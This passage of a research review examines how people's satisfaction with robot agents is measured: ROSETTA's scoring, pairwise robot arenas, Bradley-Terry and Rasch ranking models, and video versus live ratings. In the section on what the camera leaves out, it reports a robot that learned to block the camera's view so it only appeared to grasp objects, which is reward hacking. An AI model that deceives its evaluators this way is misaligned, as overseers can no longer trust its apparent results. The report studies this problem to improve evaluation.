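*s* = *a* − 1 after a yes, and *s* = −(*a* − 1) after a no.

They then rescale *s*, which runs from −4 to 4. Their written definition has a scale from 0 to 10, but the published results use 0 to 100:

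score = 100 × (*s* + 4) / 8.

Ten combinations of answers are possible:

| Follow-up answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score after "yes, more satisfied" | 50 | 62.5 | 75 | 87.5 | 100 |
| Score after "no" | 50 | 37.5 | 25 | 12.5 | 0 |

In one chain, the rater asked the arm to push the ball as far right as it could. The arm did so and scored 87.5, which means the rater answered "yes" and then "4". Another policy got the lowest score, 0, because an error in the code set the target for picking up an apple 10 centimetres too high. The arm had learned the previous task despite this error, but the language model copied the error into the next reward function, and this time the arm kept reaching for the apple without lowering its gripper enough.

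The scoring rule partly makes up for the missing "same" option. A rater who feels no different can answer no and then choose 1, "not at all" more dissatisfied, which gives a neutral score of 50. In the percentage, the same person counts as a failure, so the score is the better measure when many raters see no change.

But the follow-up question asks raters *how much more* satisfied they are, while its top answer, "completely satisfied", describes a level of satisfaction rather than a change. A rater who was already fairly happy and sees the arm fix one small fault might choose 2 because the improvement is small, or 5 because they are now completely satisfied. These answers give scores of 62.5 and 100 for the same opinion. Labels such as "slightly more" and "much more" would avoid this.

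Very different sets of answers can also give the same average score. The average is 75 if every rater says "more satisfied, 3", and it is also 75 if three-quarters of raters give the best possible answer and the rest give the worst.

### The published results

Srivastava and colleagues give these results by task length:

| Tasks | Requests | More satisfied | Satisfaction score |
|---|---|---|---|
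| Short | 80 | 84.8% | 76.4 |
| Long | 36 | 88.8% | 92.4 |

Weighting the percentages by the number of requests gives (80 × 84.8 + 36 × 88.8) / 116 = 86.0%, which matches the headline figure. The same calculation for the satisfaction score gives 81.4, but the overall score in the text of the workshop paper is 79.0.

The results for each step of a chain make the score harder to pin down:

| Request in the chain | More satisfied | Satisfaction score |
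|---|---|---|
| First | 90.0% | 90.0 |
| Second | 80.0% | 75.6 |
| Third | 80.0% | 76.9 |
| Fourth | 89.5% | 78.9 |

The researchers describe these figures as covering all the tasks, but they fit only the short ones. There were 35 first requests, and 90.0% of 35 is not a whole number. For the 20 short chains, the percentages correspond to 18, 16 and 16 out of 20, and 17 out of 19 if one answer is missing. That makes 67 out of 79, or 84.8%, which matches the published figure for short tasks. But the scores for the four steps average 80.4, not 76.4. Using 80.4 for the short tasks would raise the overall score to 84.1.

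The overall score is therefore 79, 81 or 84, depending on which published numbers one starts from. All three are far above the neutral 50, so one can safely conclude that raters usually saw an improvement. The differences would matter to someone whose rival system scored 82 and who wanted to know whether it was better. The 86% is easier to reproduce, though it has a margin of error of at least six percentage points either way.

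The score for long tasks is so high that almost all the individual answers can be inferred from it. If all 36 evaluations went into both figures, 32 were yes and four were no. The highest possible average would then be (32 × 100 + 4 × 50) / 36 = 94.4, with a 5 after every yes and a 1 after every no. An average of 92.4 means that the 36 follow-up answers fell a total of only six steps short of this on the five-point scale, so at least 26 of the 32 yes answers came with a 5. The apple failure was on a long task. If it is among the 36, it accounts for four of the six steps, and at least 30 of the 32 came with a 5.

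On long tasks, the five-point question therefore added very little to the yes/no question, and even a much better system could hardly have scored higher. One likely reason is that raters could only make requests about positions. An orange is either in the right bin or not, whereas on a short task the arm can spin a ball slightly, clumsily or beautifully. Some raters may also have chosen "completely satisfied" whenever the arm did what they asked.

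All these ratings are of simulated videos. Srivastava and colleagues also ran four chains of two requests on a real robot arm, with average success rates of 72.5% for the first request and 80.0% for the second, but they report no satisfaction figures for these trials.

### How the experts' ratings become a score

The robotics experts who assessed the reward code answered a different survey, and the researchers multiplied their answers together. The experts rated from 1 to 7 how well GPT-4o had interpreted the request, how well its plan fitted that interpretation, and how well the code fitted the plan. On a 100-point scale, the averages for short tasks were 95.7, 87.3 and 84.6. Multiplication suits this process because each step depends on the one before, and code that fits the plan perfectly is useless if the plan is wrong.

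The product of these averages is 0.957 × 0.873 × 0.846, or about 71%, but the published combined score is 78.1%. For long tasks, the product is about 60% and the published score is 78.6%. Part of the gap may arise because multiplying the ratings for each request and then averaging gives a different result from multiplying the averages. The researchers also left out requests that the experts found difficult to interpret, so the 78% describes how well ROSETTA handles clear requests, although its purpose is to handle unclear ones too.

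### Picking a favourite before rating it

Raters chose the best video in the folder and rated only that one, so the survey has no satisfaction ratings for the videos they rejected. To see how much this can matter, suppose that each of *k* videos has the same chance *q* of satisfying the rater, independently of the others, and that the rater picks a satisfying video whenever there is one. The chance that the chosen video satisfies them is

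*P* = 1 − (1 − *q*)ᵏ.

With three videos and *q* = 0.48, this is 1 − 0.52³ = 0.86. A system could therefore reach the published 86% even if each video satisfied the rater less than half the time. Each video would need to satisfy the rater 63% of the time if there were two videos, but only 28% of the time if there were six. The number of videos in a folder could vary because the researchers could run the three steps more than once for the same request.

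Assuming independence makes ROSETTA's figure for a single video too low. The variants from one pass are revisions of the same code, so if GPT-4o misunderstands the request at the start, all of them will probably fail. If the three videos always succeed or fail together, picking the best adds nothing, so the figure for a single video is also 86%. If they succeed or fail together on half of the requests and independently on the other half, it is about 74%. Nobody can tell from the published results where between 48% and 86% the real figure lies. Raters could have settled this by also filling in the form for one of the other videos, picked at random, which would have taken one to three minutes per request.

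Before the rater saw anything, the researchers also selected one policy for each variant. They took the policy from the point in training where the variant's success rate was highest or, if it never succeeded, where it had earned the most reward.

A good argument for letting raters choose is that choosing is part of how ROSETTA works, and the policy they pick is the starting point for the next request. So 86% is a fair estimate of how often someone using the system this way would be more satisfied than before, but not for a robot that trains once and then acts without showing its owner any alternatives. Such a robot couldn't rely on success rates alone to pick the policy its owner would prefer, because the raters' favourite had the highest success rate only 66% of the time.

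The chosen reward function is the best of the few offered, but the rater may still dislike it. Srivastava and colleagues therefore overstate slightly when they write that it is "by definition" the one that maximises satisfaction.

### The comparison with other systems

The researchers compared ROSETTA with Text2Reward and Eureka, two earlier systems in which a language model writes reward code. According to *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, Text2Reward converts a task description into a reward function, while Eureka also refines its code using feedback from training. Srivastava and colleagues report that ROSETTA achieved 33% better human satisfaction than these systems, but they don't specify which measure of satisfaction they used, or whether the 33% is a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. If it refers to the 86%, the earlier systems left the rater more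 satisfied about 65% of the time assuming a relative increase, or 53% assuming a difference in percentage points.

The raters also picked their favourite from several videos for Text2Reward and Eureka, which largely resolves the concern about selection when comparing the systems. If picking the best of three independent videos raised ROSETTA from 48% to 86%, it would also have raised a system from 29% to 65%. ROSETTA's lead would then be 19 percentage points before selection and 21 after it, so selection would not have created the lead. This assumes each system offered a similar number of videos, with similar variation among them. Selection could still have inflated ROSETTA's 86%, because applying it to the other systems does not lower that figure.

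The test conditions probably did more to favour ROSETTA. Text2Reward and Eureka are meant to improve behaviour towards a fixed goal over several rounds of feedback, but in this study each system got one round per request, and the goal often changed. That is a fair test of how quickly a system adapts, which is what the researchers wanted to know. On the project page, Srivastava and colleagues report that about 80% of requests changed the task's requirements, and that Text2Reward and Eureka did as well or better on the 25% that only corrected the robot's performance. (The two groups overlap.) A user who mostly wants the robot to do the same job more neatly might therefore be no happier with ROSETTA. The comparison also drew on 30 additional requests that the researchers describe as difficult, so the size of ROSETTA's lead may not apply to the main set of 116.

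The researchers also compared ROSETTA with versions that each lacked one part. Without the planning step, the satisfaction score was 22.2% lower. Without the step that interprets the request, the score for requests that depend on context, such as "other one actually", fell from 80 to 68, and the share of these requests after which raters were more satisfied fell from 84.6% to 70%. Such comparisons are a better use of the survey than the headline figure because the missing "same" answer, the confusing top label and the choice of a favourite video are present in every version, so they are unlikely to explain why one version scores lower than another.

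## How do other evaluations of embodied agents ask for a verdict?

In the ROSETTA survey, the person who made a request picked a favourite video and rated it. Other researchers have chosen different judges, shown them live robots or pairs of videos, and often asked which of two agents did better instead of whether the judges were satisfied. Of these choices, the question matters most, because people can consistently prefer one agent to another while disliking both.

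### Judging one agent at a time

The AI company DeepMind tests agents in simulated rooms, through games between two players. The *setter* gives an instruction or asks a question, and the *solver* responds. For *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (2020), raters watched recordings of agents playing these games, scored each recording as "successful" or "unsuccessful", and marked when success first occurred. In *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues turned this idea into a fixed test in a simulated house called the Playhouse, and checked the test against live judgement.

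In the live version, a person plays the setter and judges the agent during the game. Abramson and colleagues consider this closest to what they want to measure, but it is slow. An episode lasts five minutes and they ran about 2,200 per agent, or more than 180 hours of play. People also tended to give weaker agents slightly easier instructions, which makes those agents look better than they are. This is hard to correct for because people choose their own instructions.

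The fixed test, called the Standardised Test Suite, gives every agent the same 160 situations from recorded games between people. The computer replays a game up to a certain point, often the moment of the instruction, and then the agent takes over. Each agent plays each situation ten times, so raters judge 1,600 recordings per agent. They mark each recording once, at the first success or the first failure. An agent that puts a ball on the table and then knocks it off would therefore seem to count as successful, much as it would under the coded rule in *SOLE-R1*.

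The fixed test took less than a sixth of the human hours that live judgement did, and it ranked the agents in a similar order. The rank correlation between the two was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. For tests written in code, the correlation with live judgement was only 0.64.

On episodes with a known answer, the raters' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on real successes and on real failures) was close to 90%. Abramson and colleagues conclude that rating errors add little variance, but they also bring agents' scores closer together. If raters misjudge 10% of successes and 10% of failures, an agent with a true success rate of *p* scores 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*). Agents that succeed 80% and 60% of the time would then score 74% and 58%, so the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16.

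The researchers also reviewed 100 episodes in which a human player had received a failing mark. They traced 41 of the failures to the judging: 11 were plain mistakes, 15 involved an ambiguous answer, and in 15 the rater was too strict. For example, raters sometimes failed a player for typing unnecessary messages in the chat. A separate question about satisfaction would have kept such annoyances out of the success rate.

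These raters judged games that the researchers had set up. In Amazon's Alexa Prize SimBot Challenge (2023), a contest for embodied agents, the users themselves gave the ratings. In an older Alexa Prize contest, for voice chat programs with no body, customers chatted for as long as they liked, and Alexa then asked, "How do you feel about speaking with this socialbot again?" They answered aloud with a number from 1 to 5.

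This question is about the next conversation, and someone can enjoy a chat without wanting another. The answer is therefore only a rough guide to satisfaction, and *Speech Sentiment and Customer Satisfaction Estimation in Socialbot Conversations* (2020) treats it as an approximation. Rating was also optional, and only some customers did it. If the most annoyed customers left without rating, the average would be too high. But for a household robot, "Would you use it again?" might be closer to what a manufacturer needs to know than a question about one task.

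### Comparing two agents

MineRL BASALT, a contest for agents that play the building game Minecraft, has human judges compare agents. *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* (2021) argues that human judges are unavoidable for tasks that are hard to define formally, because almost any automatic measure would need such a definition. The organisers accepted that human answers vary and that rerunning the evaluation would not give exactly the same numbers.

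Judges watched two videos of the same task from the same starting point in the game. The 2022 form, which *BEDD* (2023) reproduces, asked them to "select which one of the two is better at solving the task". Judges also said which player looked more human. Asking both questions is useful because an agent could be efficient and still move in a way no person would.

The organisers required workers to have at least five hours of experience with Minecraft and a long, nearly perfect record on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Workers also had to justify their answers in writing. The organisers still threw out 417 answers, about one in eight, for problems such as copied or irrelevant justifications. This left 3,049 answers from 65 workers, according to *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback* (2023). *Retrospective on the 2021 BASALT Competition on Learning from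 Human Feedback* (2022) reports that the previous year's contest had also needed thousands of comparisons before the ranking became reasonably stable.

RoboArena applied the method to real robots. Atreya and colleagues collected 612 comparisons of seven policies and let evaluators decide what made one policy preferable. Evaluators see only a network address for each policy, which matters because many of them may have their own policies in the ranking. Under the credit scheme, anyone who runs a comparison for the network earns a comparison for their own policy.

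Jangir, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RobotArena ∞*, avoided the labour of running robots by turning recordings of real ones into simulated scenes. Mechanical Turk workers watched two policies side by side, described what each robot did, and then chose the better one or declared a tie. They made 8,749 comparisons of six policies. Jangir and colleagues found that asking for a written explanation made the answers more accurate. The workers' ranking of the policies also matched the ranking based on progress scores from an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

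Workers first had to get at least 8 of 10 practice pairs right. The researchers chose pairs with an obvious winner, so the quiz screens out people who aren't paying attention but doesn't test how well the rest judge close pairs. Jangir and colleagues describe their workers as everyday end-users, the people robots should eventually serve. The workers' backgrounds fit that description, but in this study they were outside observers who had not asked the robots to do anything.

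Nguyen, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a larger successor in *RoboColosseum*. They argue that evaluations run by students and volunteers are difficult to sustain, and they hired up to 30 full-time operators instead. In six weeks, the operators made 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites, including homes, offices and factories. They tested five robot policies and three general-purpose AI models on several kinds of robot. For each comparison, the operator recorded a winner or a tie, a progress score for each system, written comments, and the difficulty of the task from 1 to 10.

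| Evaluation | Who judges | What they see | What they decide | Amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, live | The person giving instructions | Their own game with the agent | Whether the agent succeeded | About 2,200 episodes per agent |
| DeepMind, recorded | Hired raters | One recording | First success or first failure | 1,600 recordings per agent |
| Alexa Prize voice chat | Customers | Their own conversation | How they feel about speaking again, 1 to 5 | Only customers who chose to rate |
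| BASALT 2022 | 65 online workers | Two Minecraft videos | Which is better at the task, or a draw | 3,049 answers |
| RoboArena | Evaluators at seven institutions | Two live robot runs | Which they prefer, plus progress from 0 to 100 | 612 comparisons |
| RobotArena ∞ | Online workers | Two simulated videos | Which performed better, or a tie | 8,749 comparisons |
| RoboColosseum | Up to 30 full-time operators | Two live robot runs | Which wins, or a tie, plus progress | 5,699 comparisons |

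### From choices to scores

A *pairwise comparison* produces only a winner, a loser or a tie. Researchers could rank agents by counting wins, but this is unfair if some agents faced weaker opponents. The usual solution is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives agents A and B the scores *a* and *b*, and assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*a* − *b*))).

If *a* = 1.5 and *b* = 0.5, the probability is 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 0.73, so roughly 73 out of 100 raters should prefer A. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5.

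Researchers use the formula in reverse, searching for the scores that make the raters' choices most probable. If 75 of 100 raters prefer A to B, the odds are 3 to 1, and *a* − *b* = ln 3, or about 1.10. Suppose B also beats a third agent, C, by 75 to 25. The gap between A and C is then 2.20, and the model predicts that 90% of raters would prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them. Eight agents form 28 pairs, so it helps that researchers don't need equally good data on every pair.

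The prediction fails if preferences are circular. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by 75 to 25, the model gives the three agents equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. This can happen when agents are good at different things. Atreya and colleagues note that a specialised policy may win on the kind of task it specialises in and lose elsewhere, and that a task can be too easy or too hard to reveal any difference between policies. They therefore added terms to the model for task difficulty and for how well each policy suits the task, which ranked the policies more accurately than the standard model.

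Jangir and colleagues recorded ties but left them out when they calculated the scores, which can make two nearly indistinguishable agents look far apart. Suppose that 80 of 100 raters call a tie, 15 prefer A and 5 prefer B. Without the ties, A wins 15 of 20 comparisons, and the gap is 1.10, the same as for a 75 to 25 win with no ties. If each tie counts as half a win for each agent, A still leads, but only by 55 to 45, and the gap is 0.20.

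The number of comparisons needed depends on how stable the ranking has to be. When Nguyen and colleagues drew random samples from their data, they needed about 1,123 comparisons to put 90% of pairs in the same order as the full ranking, and about 4,755 to reach 95%. When they chose the most informative pairs, 400 to 500 comparisons were enough for about 90% agreement, compared with roughly 1,000 when they chose pairs evenly.

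### Ranking agents that nobody likes

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 1.5 and 0.5 lead to the same predictions as scores of −8.5 and −9.5, so no score on this scale means "good enough".

A survey that asks only which of two robot arms is better doesn't measure whether people are satisfied with either. Suppose 100 people rate two arms from 1 (very dissatisfied) to 5 (very satisfied). Seventy-three give arm A a 2 and arm B a 1, and the other 27 do the opposite, so everybody is dissatisfied with both. Another 100 people rate two much better arms. Seventy-three give the first a 5 and the second a 4, and the other 27 do the opposite, so everybody is satisfied with both. If the survey had asked only which arm was better, the result would have been 73 to 27 in both cases, with the same gap in scores.

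The same thing happens when agents differ in how often they complete a task. Nguyen and colleagues rank systems with a *Rasch model*, which gives each system an ability and each task a difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

The table below applies this formula to agent A, with an ability of 1, and agent B, with an ability of 0, assuming that they succeed or fail independently and that raters prefer the agent that succeeds.

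| | Easier task (difficulty 0) | Harder task (difficulty 4) |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 73.1% | 4.7% |
| B succeeds | 50.0% | 1.8% |
| Both succeed | 36.6% | 0.1% |
| Both fail | 13.4% | 93.5% |
| A's share of wins when only one succeeds | 73.1% | 73.1% |

Agent A wins 73.1% of the decisive comparisons on each task, even though both agents almost always fail on the harder one. Nguyen and colleagues therefore record the result of each run as well as the winner. In their model, two failures are evidence that a task is hard, and two successes are evidence that it is easy. A plain comparison would record a tie in both cases.

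Their results show that a system can rank first and still fail most of its tasks. They sorted the tasks into six categories, such as stacking and handling cloth, and estimated how often each system would beat an imaginary average one, counting a tie as half a win. The policy MolmoAct2 scored between 58% and 77%, the highest of the five robot policies in every category, but it completed only 6% to 13% of its tasks. No other system completed more than 13% in any category. The system with the higher progress score won each comparison, so these figures don't come from raters' votes, but a ranking based on votes could also hide a high failure rate.

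Researchers can reduce the problem by including a familiar point of reference. In the 2022 BASALT contest, the organisers also ranked two human players and an agent that acted at random, so readers could see how close each entry came to human play. A satisfaction survey could include a video people have already called acceptable. An agent that usually loses to that video is probably not good enough, even if it ranks above the other agents.

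### Choosing between comparisons and ratings

The main advantage of comparisons is that raters don't need to share a scale. Suppose a strict rater would give agent A a 3 and agent B a 2, and a lenient rater would give them a 5 and a 4. Both prefer A. But if the strict rater sees only A and the lenient rater sees only B, B scores higher, 4 to 3. A comparison removes this error because the same person judges both agents. It also removes the effect of differences between locations, as long as both agents face the same scene and instruction. RoboArena depends on this because its evaluators choose their own tasks.

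Comparisons also help when ratings bunch at the top of the scale, as they did for long tasks in the ROSETTA survey. A direct comparison might have shown differences that those ratings did not.

Ratings are better than comparisons for deciding whether an agent is good enough to use. The Alexa Prize organisers set a target for their voice chat contest of a 20-minute conversation and a rating of at least 4 out of 5. Every entrant could miss that target, whereas a contest based on comparisons always has a leader. The BASALT organisers also rescaled the scores on each task so that the average entry scored zero, so an entry could score above zero even if every agent did badly.

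Atreya and colleagues used ratings to check their comparisons. After each comparison, the evaluators ran the other five policies on the same task and scored their progress, which produced a reference ranking from 4,284 rollouts. The ranking from preferences was closer to this reference than a conventional evaluation on 17 fixed tasks. The test favoured the preferences somewhat, because they came from the same tasks and evaluators as the reference scores. A ranking based on the progress scores from the compared pairs was also close to the reference, and Atreya and colleagues recommend reporting both rankings.

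A progress score doesn't measure satisfaction, so a satisfaction survey needs its own rating question. Raters who have watched two videos can rate each from 1 to 5 and then say which they prefer. This takes a few seconds longer than the comparison alone, but two five-point ratings can carry up to 4.6 bits of information, against 1 bit for a choice between two videos. When a rater gives both videos the same rating, the preference still separates them, and the rating shows whether the rater liked both or neither.

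## What does watching a video do to a rating?

Most of the raters described so far watched recordings rather than live robots. A recording can mislead them in two ways. It shows only one rollout, and the same policy would have behaved differently on another run. It also shows that rollout incompletely, because an ordinary video gives no information about touch and only hints of depth. More videos help with the first problem but not the second, since videos filmed from the same bad angle all leave out the same thing.

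### One rollout out of many

Rollouts of the same policy differ because objects start in slightly different places, sensors are noisy, and some policies choose their actions partly at random. Suppose one policy succeeds in 80% of rollouts and another in 60%. A rater sees one randomly chosen video of each policy and prefers a success to a failure.

- The better policy looks better if it succeeds and the other one fails, which happens in 0.8 × 0.4 = 32% of cases.
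- The worse policy looks better in 0.6 × 0.2 = 12% of cases.
- In the other 56%, both succeed or both fail, and the rater sees a tie.

If the survey has no "tie" option and raters split evenly between equal videos, the worse policy wins 40% of the time (12% outright and 28% from ties). Ratings of a single policy have the same problem. If raters give every success a 5 and every failure a 2, the better policy's true average is 4.4, but a survey with one video will give either 5 or 2.

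Adding raters doesn't help if they all watch the same two videos. In 12% of such surveys, even a thousand careful raters would unanimously judge the worse policy to be better.

*ICPL* (Yu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which a person watches six videos of simulated robots and picks the best and the worst. A language model then writes new reward code based on those choices, and the cycle repeats. The preprint, *ICPL* (2024), reports that 20 volunteers compared videos of a humanoid jump produced this way and one produced without human feedback, and 17 preferred the first. If they had chosen at random, the probability of at least 17 preferring the first would have been about 0.1%. This is strong evidence about those two videos but much weaker evidence about the two methods, because each method contributed only one video, which a volunteer had already picked as its best.

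Showing several videos of each policy does help. The table gives the chance that each policy has more successes among the videos shown:

| Videos of each policy | Better policy ahead | Tie | Worse policy ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32.0% | 56.0% | 12.0% |
| 5 | 64.3% | 21.5% | 14.2% |
| 20 | 89.2% | 5.2% | 5.6% |

With five videos instead of one, there are fewer ties, so the worse policy comes out ahead slightly more often, but the increase is far larger for the better policy.

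A researcher who wants to rule out luck needs more videos still. The usual approach is to ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (80% *power*) while accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. For success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of rollouts per policy is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)².

For 60% and 80%, this is 7.84 × 0.40 / 0.04, or about 80 rollouts. For 70% and 80%, it is about 290. The robot papers discussed earlier often used far fewer rollouts. With 20 per policy, the typical number in *SOLE-R1*'s simulated tests, a researcher would detect the difference between 60% and 80% less than a third of the time.

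Satisfaction ratings sometimes need fewer rollouts than this, because they can also reflect behaviour that hardly varies between runs. An arm that moves jerkily probably does so on every run. If each policy's ratings have a standard deviation of half a point across runs, and two policies differ by half a point on average, about 16 rollouts of each are enough. But if the ratings depend mostly on whether the task succeeded, the larger numbers apply.

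### What the camera leaves out

Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained simulated robots using people's choices between pairs of video clips (*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, 2017). OpenAI's post about this work, *Learning from human preferences*, describes a robot that was supposed to grasp objects but learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The robot learned this because its training rewarded whatever looked right to the raters, but the same camera angle could also mislead people who were only filling in a survey.

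The illusion works because a camera flattens the scene. A point that is *X* to the side of the camera's line of sight and *Z* in front of it appears at a distance proportional to *X*/*Z* from the centre of the picture, so every point on a straight line from the camera lands in the same place. Suppose the object is one metre from the camera and the hand stops 10 centimetres short of it. The hand covers the object in the picture, and the only clue is that the hand looks 11% bigger than it would if it had reached the object. Few raters know how big it should look. A second camera at a right angle to the first would show the gap.

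Christiano and colleagues told raters in their robot tasks to "only decide on events you actually witness in the clip". This discourages guessing, but it doesn't help with an illusion, because the rater believes they have witnessed a grasp. OpenAI reports solving this more effectively by adding thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

Video doesn't convey touch, whatever the camera angle. A gripper can squeeze a ripe tomato much too hard without visibly damaging it, and someone taking a cup from a robot's hand can feel whether the robot lets go too late. Raters who watch a video have to infer the grip's force and the timing of the release, or ignore them.

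Playback speed also matters. If a researcher plays a video at *k* times its real speed, the robot appears to move *k* times as fast, with *k*² times the acceleration and *k*³ times the jerk. At double speed, an arm looks twice as fast and eight times as jerky. Raters may praise its pace and criticise its roughness when the video has exaggerated both.

A clip can also be too short. The videos in the ROSETTA survey lasted two to six seconds. If a ball rolls back out of the bin just after the video ends, the rater will report a success. Longer clips avoid this, but raters have to remember more, and their attention may drift.

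Memory is a bigger problem when raters compare a clip with an earlier one. The volunteers in *ICPL* waited several hours between rounds while new policies trained, and ROSETTA's raters could wait a day. *ICPL* handles the final choice well, because the volunteer compares the best videos from all the rounds. A survey that asks about improvement can replay the old clip beside the new one, which takes only a few seconds.

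Some facts are hard to judge even from a complete video at normal speed. One *ICPL* task was to make a humanoid run as fast as possible, and the reward code counted its forward speed. A rater can easily misjudge that speed if the humanoid changes direction. When it veers to the side, its legs move as fast as before but it makes less progress forwards, and when it runs towards the camera, it hardly moves across the screen. *ICPL* warns that volunteers' rankings of the videos may not reflect the task accurately. The researchers also excluded a robot dog that had to follow random commands, because people couldn't tell from the videos whether it was obeying.

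Yu and colleagues compared five volunteers with a simulated rater that always chose according to the true task score. These are the improvements over a version with no feedback:

| Task | Simulated rater | Volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| Fly a small drone | 52.4% | 55.4% |
| Make a four-legged "ant" run | 28.8% | 19.2% |
| Make a humanoid run | 11.1% | 1.0% |
| Turn an object in a hand (Shadow) | 39.6% | 13.3% |
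| Turn an object in a hand (Allegro) | 4.8% | 1.1% |

The volunteers did worse than the simulated rater on four of the five tasks, and their feedback barely helped the humanoid. Poor visibility is only one possible reason. The simulated rater knew each policy's average score over many parallel simulations, while the volunteers saw a video, so they also had too few rollouts to judge from. The researchers also used a different language model for the volunteers, and scores varied a lot between runs. The table shows the loss from judging by video instead of by the true score, but not how much of that loss comes from poor visibility.

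### Experiments that compare video with live viewing

*Comparing Human Robot Interaction Scenarios Using Live and Video Based Methods* describes a 2006 pilot study by Woods, Walters and colleagues in which a robot brought a TV remote control to a seated person from the front, the left or the right. Fifteen people experienced this live and also watched a video of it with an actor in the chair. Half of them saw the live version first.

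In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021) assigned 120 people to watch the same scene in one of four ways, and analysed the answers of 119. In the scene, a child-sized humanoid robot called Roboy talked to an actor for about four and a half minutes. Participants watched on an ordinary screen, on a 3D screen, through a virtual reality headset, or live in the room, and even the live group only observed.

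In *Influence of Simulation and Interactivity on Human Perceptions of a Robot*, Tsoi, Sterneck and colleagues (2024) also tested the effect of taking part. They divided 160 people into four equal groups. One group met a wheeled robot in a laboratory, one steered a character around a simulated copy of the laboratory, and the other two watched recordings of either the real or the simulated sessions. In one task, the robot led the participant along a path. In the other, it led them to four pictures, where they counted objects to help identify fakes. Each viewer watched a different participant's session, so the videos covered 40 real and 40 simulated sessions, and the viewers' ratings did not all depend on how one session happened to go.

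Hauser, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *VID2REAL HRI*, filmed a four-legged robot from the point of view of a passer-by whose help it needed to open a door. The robot either waited silently, asked for help, turned its head towards the person and then the door, or asked and turned its head. Online, 385 people watched all four versions. The researchers then repeated two versions live at the same door, with 13 people for the silent robot and 13 for the one that asked and turned its head.

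The table shows how the judgements compare:

| Judgement | Experiment | Result | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot's speed | Woods and colleagues | 13 of 15 people gave the same answer live and on video | Yes |
| Least-liked direction of approach | Woods and colleagues | 11 of 13 gave the same answer | Mostly |
| Favourite direction of approach | Woods and colleagues | 8 of 14 gave the same answer | For the group, but not for many individuals |
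| How close the robot stopped | Woods and colleagues | 60% to 80% gave the same answer, depending on direction | Partly |
| Likability, eeriness, intention to buy | Mara and colleagues | No significant differences | Perhaps, but the experiment could miss small differences |
| Feeling of immediacy | Mara and colleagues | 4.9 out of 7 live, 3.4 on an ordinary screen | No |
| Competence when leading the way | Tsoi and colleagues | 4.65 out of 7 in person, 5.05 on video of the real robot | No, video was higher |
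| Competence in the picture task | Tsoi and colleagues | 5.56 for participants, 5.20 for viewers, real and simulated together | No, video was lower |
| Discomfort, appeal as a social partner | Tsoi and colleagues | No significant differences | Perhaps |
| Social intelligence | Hauser and colleagues | Asking and turning the head added 0.68 points out of 5 on video and 0.52 live | Yes, for the comparison |

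Woods and colleagues describe the agreement between live and video ratings in their pilot as moderate to high, but some of it would be expected by chance. In both versions, 11 of 13 people liked the approach from the front least. Two unrelated sets of answers with those totals would agree 74% of the time, so the observed 85% is fairly weak evidence. For speed, expected chance agreement was 47% and observed agreement was 87%, which is much better evidence that people judge speed similarly on video.

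For favourite direction, one person chose the front, six chose the left and seven chose the right, and these totals were the same live and on video. But six of the 14 people changed their answer between the two. A manufacturer choosing a default direction would have learned the same thing from the video, but someone trying to find out what one owner wants could easily have got it wrong. Woods and colleagues explain that many people had no strong preference between left and right. Some of them might also have changed their answer between two live trials, so the video may not have caused the changes.

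Physical details also changed the live experience. Some people stretched out their legs, and the robot stopped at their feet, too far away for them to reach the remote control. Someone watching a video of the robot approaching an actor couldn't have had this problem.

Mara and colleagues tentatively conclude that how people watch a humanoid makes no substantial difference to how they evaluate it. They acknowledge that they designed the experiment to detect only medium to large effects. With about 30 people per group and a standard deviation of 1.3 points, two groups would have to differ by about 0.9 points on the seven-point scale for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Smaller differences than that would usually matter in a satisfaction survey. Even the live group only watched, so the experiment can't show how people would rate a robot that was helping them.

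The competence results in Tsoi and colleagues' experiment point in opposite directions, so a researcher can't correct video ratings by subtracting a fixed amount. The effects were small, and several were close to the usual significance threshold in an experiment that tested many differences. The live participants came from flyers and word of mouth, while everyone else signed up online, so some of the gap may come from differences in who took part.

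People rated the simulated robot as better at understanding social situations than the real one, by about 0.3 points out of 5 in both tasks. They also found the simulated versions more mentally demanding and more frustrating. Raters who are annoyed with a simulation might blame the robot, which would be a problem for satisfaction surveys that use simulated robots.

Hauser and colleagues' comparison of two versions of the robot carried over well from video to real life, although they had chosen the two versions that differed most. The level of the ratings carried over less well. Online, people rated how far they agreed that the person in the video responded as they would have, which the researchers used as a measure of willingness to help. The silent robot averaged 3.4 out of 5, slightly above the midpoint. In person, only one of 13 people opened the door for the silent robot, compared with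 11 of 13 when the robot asked and turned its head. The online answers would have given a misleading idea of how often people help a silent robot, although an average on an agreement scale isn't a percentage and the live participants were all aged 18 to 28.

None of the four experiments asked people how satisfied they were. The closest questions were about comfort, liking and intention to buy. None of the robots sorted fruit or packed boxes, tasks where the rater has to see whether a gripper is holding something. The best guess from this evidence is that clear differences between behaviours carry over from video to real life, at least for groups. Exact levels, small differences and one person's preferences are less certain, and all of these conclusions are less certain for a robot arm that handles objects.

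### The case for video

Live studies are slow. The largest controlled live study that Woods and colleagues had run before their pilot involved 28 people and took about two months. Someone has to find local people, schedule them one at a time and keep a robot working. This work is a bigger obstacle than pay. Tsoi and colleagues paid live participants $15 an hour and online participants the same rate, $5 for an estimated 20 minutes.

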